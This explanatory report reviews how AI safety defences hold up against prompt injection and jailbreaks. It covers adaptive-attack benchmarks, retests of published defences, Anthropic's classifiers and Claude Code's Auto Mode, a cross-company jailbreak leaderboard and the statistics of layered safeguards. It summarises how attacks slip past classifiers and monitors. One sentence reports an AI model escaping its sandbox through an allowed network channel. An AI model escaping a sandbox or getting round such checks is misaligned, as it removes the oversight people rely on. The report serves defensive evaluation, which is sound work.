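
Developers usually know the attacks on a static list while they are building a defence. They may train the model on those attacks or adjust the settings until the attacks fail. Success on the list is then little evidence that the defence will stop attacks they hadn't seen.

A real attacker can also learn from each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much this helps. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model must do a job, such as reviewing a paper or sorting support tickets, while an attacker tries to make it leak a secret or reach the wrong decision. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

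The table shows attack success when Jain and colleagues counted only the first few rounds of the same 945 contests:

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Attack success was still rising at round 15, so the final figures aren't upper limits. These models had only their makers' safety training, so the table measures the effect of the test method rather than the strength of a published defence.

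More tries would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. To isolate the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 tries without letting them see their earlier attempts or the defender's replies. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36. The test covered only three scenarios, but the difference is too large to be chance. An attacker who learns can therefore do much better than the formula for repeated independent tries predicts.

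The attacks in a static list may also fail because they often come from tests of other models. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each one three times against all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had found them on, but in only 12% against the other two. A new model could therefore do well on an old list without being any harder to attack. However, sequences found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

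### Realistic budgets and access

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, and they argue that a defence doesn't offer that kind of security if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Athalye and colleagues took a similar view of image classifiers, writing that a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

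Someone choosing a defence may reasonably disagree. A tenfold increase in cost could put off a scammer who earns a few cents per attempt, even if it hardly matters to a government. The retest doesn't show what real attackers would spend, but many of its successful attacks took few queries. Across the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed against the stronger combinations.

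The attack on circuit breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel took more resources. It needed a model without safety training, 32 sessions of five tries for every case and repeated updates to the attacking model. A well-funded group could run this attack, but most individuals couldn't, and the paper doesn't show how well an attack with fewer resources would have done.

Access may be a bigger difference than computing power. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot sees every answer, but someone who plants an instruction in a web page may never learn what another person's agent did with it, and certainly won't see a detector's confidence score. The attacker could first practise on their own copy of the system. The 67% success rate in the replay test suggests that this would often work. However, each trial replayed a whole sequence of inputs, and a single planted message would probably succeed less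 often.

The attacker in the ICML benchmark could also start a new conversation for every attempt. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, and attack success fell from 57% to 31%. It fell further, to 15%, when they also told the attacker that the defender had a memory. But a product benefits from this memory only if it can stop attackers from starting new conversations.

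### Partial protection and combined defences

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop less determined ones. PIGuard and MELON both cut the success rate of the fixed attack on Gemini from 30% to zero. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors, though limited, are useful because they can block unsophisticated attacks. However, Gemini completed fewer of its ordinary tasks with either defence.

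The contest gives some evidence that MELON made attacks harder for people too. In matched challenges, the share of submissions that succeeded was lower with MELON than without it on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, for example, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. For several other defences, the share rose on most models, as with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it went from 9.3% to 23.8%. This rise doesn't show that PromptGuard helped the attackers, because participants chose which challenges to try and how often, so the two groups of submissions may have differed in skill and effort.

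Companies often use several defences together, but the retest mainly covers single ones. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but they give no separate figures for these. The AgentDojo table does include one kind of combination, PIGuard added to the Meta SecAlign version of Llama 3.3, which has a defence trained into the model. Attackers had a 64% success rate against this combination, compared with 61% against PIGuard and ordinary Llama 3.3. Meta SecAlign therefore didn't reduce how often attacks eventually succeeded, but it raised the median number of queries from 45 to 93, which could matter if the attacker has a limited number of tries. We can infer little from these results about systems with three or more layers, or about defences that act after an attack has succeeded.

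### Defences that the retests left out

All twelve defences failed to some degree, but this doesn't mean that every defence would. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In this design, an agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction in an email can't add a new action to the plan.

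That is a sensible reason not to run the test, but it means that the retest excluded the design most likely to withstand it. Five of the researchers who ran the retest, including Carlini and Tramèr, had helped to develop CaMeL. The team wasn't simply protecting its own work, though, because the retest included Prompt Sandwiching, and one member had written the guide to it that the paper cites. CaMeL's developers don't present it as a general solution. An agent can't plan everything in advance if the right action depends on what a document says, so these defences suit fewer tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing them on tasks in which the untrusted text does affect the plan.

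Other retests make it less likely that the twelve were unusually weak. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, whatever the result. The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues comes closest to an unselected sample. It covered all the defences of a certain type at one conference, apart from two with mathematical proofs of security, and two of the nine it tested held.

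Simple defences can sometimes reduce the success of even adaptive attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's prompt telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Over six scenarios, attack success fell from 41% to 26%. The paragraph was aimed at false claims of authority, and its benefit was roughly limited to those. In one scenario, a forged update to a paper's review scores fooled the models in 13 of 45 contests without the paragraph and in none with it, though the true rate with it could still be as high as 8%. In another scenario, where the attacker tried to extract a password, the attack succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

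### Language models compared with image classifiers

The image researchers had a clearly defined problem. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most a set amount. Rando and colleagues argue that neither condition carries over to language models, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and an attacker can write anything. Defences are hard to compare when researchers haven't agreed on which attacks they should withstand.

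Finding the strongest attack has also become harder. A program can change an image's pixels gradually and measure whether each change helps, but text consists of separate words, and changing one can alter the meaning completely. Programs found better attacks on image classifiers than people could, but people still often find better attacks on language models, as they did in the contest.

This makes it difficult to copy adversarial training, the one approach that held up for images. It needs a strong attack that a program can run at every training step, which a contest with 500 people can't provide. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and circuit breakers used training examples that were prepared in advance or came from weaker automated methods. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early adversarial training for images, which also failed against attackers who adapted.

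A failed attack is also weaker evidence of a strong defence than it used to be. The search beat GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard in only 49% of cases, which could mean that the defence was strong or that the search was poor. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for outsiders to try.

Rando and colleagues note some more optimistic views. Some researchers think preventing a harmful answer may be easier than labelling every image correctly, because a model can refuse any doubtful request. Others think a system with several imperfect safeguards could make successful attacks rare enough in practice. Rando and colleagues want more work on small, precisely defined problems, where researchers can at least tell whether a new defence is better than the last one.

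## Defences inside deployed products

Companies can keep repairing their defences after release, so commercial products should hold up better than research checkpoints, and some do. But companies' published test results also depend on which attacks the testers tried. In August 2026, a researcher's attack worked in 10 of 15 attempts against a product that had stopped every attack in a test published less than three weeks earlier.

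### From research paper to product

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained an OpenAI model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text in web pages or tool results. OpenAI first used the method in a product, GPT-4o mini, in July 2024. It promised that the model would be better at resisting users' attempts to override the developer's instructions, but not that it would resist them all. Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published examples of such attempts succeeding.

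Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, which screen what users send to a model and what it writes back, have a longer public record. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates examples of both. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is less useful to them.

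*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype defence that more than 180 invited outsiders attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for a commercial service. Anthropic built a revised version that increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing power by 23.7%. In an automated test, the revised version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

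The 3,000 hours of human testing therefore covered a system that Anthropic couldn't sell. In February 2025 the company put a more practical version online for anyone to attack. Over about a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which judges the whole exchange. The earlier system judged the model's answers without the questions, and an answer can look harmless out of context. To save money, the new system runs a cheap check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. It costs a fortieth as much to run as a basic version of the same idea and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

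Automated attacks have also improved. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The attack triggers the classifier many times during its search, so a company that monitors accounts over time may notice it. Someone who downloads a research checkpoint and tests it one prompt at a time does not have this extra layer of monitoring.

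In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every leading system it tested, but that for some models the time needed to find one had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Developers had apparently made the greatest effort where they thought the danger was greatest, so a result for biology is weak evidence of how well the same product is protected against other misuse.

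### Auto Mode's two tests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission first. In *Auto Mode*, a classifier instead reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive or risky. A detector also scans web pages, files and tool results for injected instructions. Auto Mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in mid-August 2026.

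Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users were approving 97% of permission requests, probably many without reading them. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of prompt injection. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside a test, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in Auto Mode.

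Rehberger wanted to know how well this result would still hold against an attack designed for the product. He described his attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), on the blog he writes as "wunderwuzzi". The attack succeeded if it ran the attacker's code on the user's computer. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the exact counts.

| | Test commissioned by Anthropic | Rehberger's test |
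|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 72 scenarios, optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | Three versions of an attack aimed at Auto Mode |
| Attempts | 10 per scenario | 5 per version |
| Successes against Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 720 | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 |

Rehberger made only five attempts, and his three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. But even 15% would be a serious weakness in a default setting, because an attacker can reuse a working method on other people.

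The two attacks were also of different types. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, agreed with a reader that Rehberger's wasn't a classic injection, since the model never followed instructions from the attacker. Every step looked reasonable on its own. A detector that searches for injected instructions would have found nothing, and a classifier that checks each action separately for danger could have approved them all. In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and issued a command to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode blocked the command.

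Anthropic closed Rehberger's private report as "Informative" and told him, in his paraphrase, that Auto Mode was a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". It had not commented publicly when The Next Web published its article, and it didn't mention the attack when it updated its own announcement in October. Crosley notes that early September releases of Claude Code reduced what Auto Mode approves without asking, but Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that this would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

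That reply is hard to reconcile with what Cat Wu of Anthropic told an audience shortly before the launch. Willison reported her saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic was more careful in the launch announcement, where it warned that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. In its documentation, it likewise tells companies to use fixed rules, which the classifier can't override, to block actions that must never happen.

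### What zero successes can establish

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 720 attempts, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. A higher success rate would probably have produced at least one success, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%.

But the attempts weren't fully independent, because there were only 72 scenarios. If an attack always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario, repeating it ten times adds no information. The effective sample size is then 72, and the upper bound rises to about 4%. The true bound for attacks like these is between the two figures.

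Neither figure applies to other kinds of attack. A sample can put a limit on the success rate only for the population it came from, and Rehberger's attack came from outside that population, so 0 of 720 and 10 of 15 can both be correct.

The commissioned test also provides little evidence of how much Auto Mode helped, because the attacks rarely worked without it. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The attacks came from work on an older model, and such attacks often transfer badly, as the retests with adaptive attackers showed.

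The same scenarios were more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about two-thirds. Anthropic's figures may already have been out of date when published, because OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer shortly before.

Other tests found that Auto Mode missed many attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks withheld from Anthropic. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

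The highest miss rate comes from a test with no attacker. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes how researchers from two universities gave an earlier version of Auto Mode 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately unclear limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Auto Mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what was allowed. This may be partly because it allowed edits to files inside the project without sending them to the classifier.

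Auto Mode can still be an improvement for most users. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those run in Auto Mode, 2.4% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. People chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence that the classifier catches more than a tired person does. Both results are about average protection, not the worst case that Rehberger's attack represents. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack, which worked on both Claude Code's Auto Mode and Codex's automatic reviewer.

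### The same attacks on four companies' models

Companies usually choose their own tests, which makes their products hard to compare. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran identical attacks on four leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. It tested 1,000 random combinations of these and 500 that experts had helped put together.

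The harmful requests covered five areas of threat, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area. They then estimated how much an attacker would spend on average to find one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
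|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

This is strong evidence that some companies defend their models much better than others against well-known attacks. All four models faced the same requests, so an easier test can't explain the gap. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an estimated cost of only $24 in Grok's weakest area, cyber threats.

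The dollar figures cover only random search with FAR.AI's tools. With expert guidance, 77% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, so an expert would need only one or two tries. The table doesn't include the cost of the expert's time. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of calculating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking.

For the two models that held, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, based on a test in which none of 1,000 random combinations of techniques succeeded. That result gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that would work. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample represented them evenly, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist.

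FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It deliberately made the test static, to set a minimum standard, and states that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. Failing is more informative, because it shows that existing public techniques are enough to break the product.

Maintaining a product doesn't always make it safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

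### Why layers may not add up

FAR.AI recommends using several safeguards together, and most large products do. The usual argument is that the next layer may catch an attack that gets past the first. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% still do when both layers miss the same attacks.

In general, if the layers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

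*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. For two layers that each miss 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 would let through 5.5% of attacks, more than five times the figure for independent layers.

Long before language models, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently and found that they didn't (cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, 2026). Safeguards for language models can also fail together because an attacker can search for an input that beats them all.

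In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. One was a *guard model*, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. Two were small classifiers that read Vicuna's activations. The others were two filters for unusual text, a prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that sends the model several altered copies of each request and takes a vote. The researchers ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately on 100 harmful requests, then against several combinations directly, and repeated everything three times.

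The obvious way to predict the result of combining layers is to count the requests on which the attack succeeded against every layer when each was tested alone. The table compares this prediction with the measured attack success rate.

| Combination | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single layer in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
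| Both activation classifiers | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One text filter and the voting method | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The attack succeeded more often than predicted in all five combinations without the guard model, including two not shown here. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Using six layers helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates would have given a much less accurate prediction. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and between 65% and 75% of the time against each of the six weaker safeguards, five of which made no measurable difference. The product of the six safeguards' rates is only 14%, because multiplying them counts the undefended model's own refusals again for every layer.

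Alotaibi and Ahmed expected that safeguards might fail together because they all depend on the same underlying model, but they didn't find clear evidence of this. The correlations between pairs of the six weaker safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, and two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation within the same range, at 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever defence is in place. These differences in difficulty explained about 71% of the correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2.

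The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. It blocked 786 of a shared set of 800 attack prompts, while one text filter and one activation classifier blocked none. Its effectiveness also depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of the first attacker's attempts and 19% of a second attacker's. The second attacker used another language model to rewrite its prompts and had a thirtieth of the search budget.

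Adding layers of defence increased false refusals more than it reduced successful attacks. Of 100 harmless prompts, Vicuna refused 8 on its own and 26 with the guard model. With all seven layers it refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. Successful attacks fell from 9 in 300 with the guard model alone to 7 in 300 with all seven layers, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the full set of layers refused 398 of 400.

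Commercial products may still benefit from layers despite these results. Vicuna is a weak, outdated model, most of the safeguards were simple, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them in only one order. A company can also tune its layers to work together, as Anthropic did when it made a classifier that uses little compute pass suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. But the experiment shows that testing each layer separately can't replace testing the assembled product, for either safety or false refusals.

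Layered defences can also stop each other from working. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences that protect an agent's stored memories. One of them could no longer reach the memory store once it was wrapped in the others, and it failed on every question until the researchers fixed the fault. They noticed it because the program crashed. If the program had returned empty results instead, they could have mistaken those for a genuine measurement.

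A layer is more likely to fail independently of the others if it does a different job. Rehberger, Willison and Crosley all recommend running coding agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited network access and no access to passwords. A sandbox restricts every command, whether or not it looks suspicious, so an attack that gets past a classifier may still do little damage. But a sandbox has gaps if the agent needs outside information. Crosley mentions an OpenAI model that escaped through one of the few network channels its sandbox allowed.
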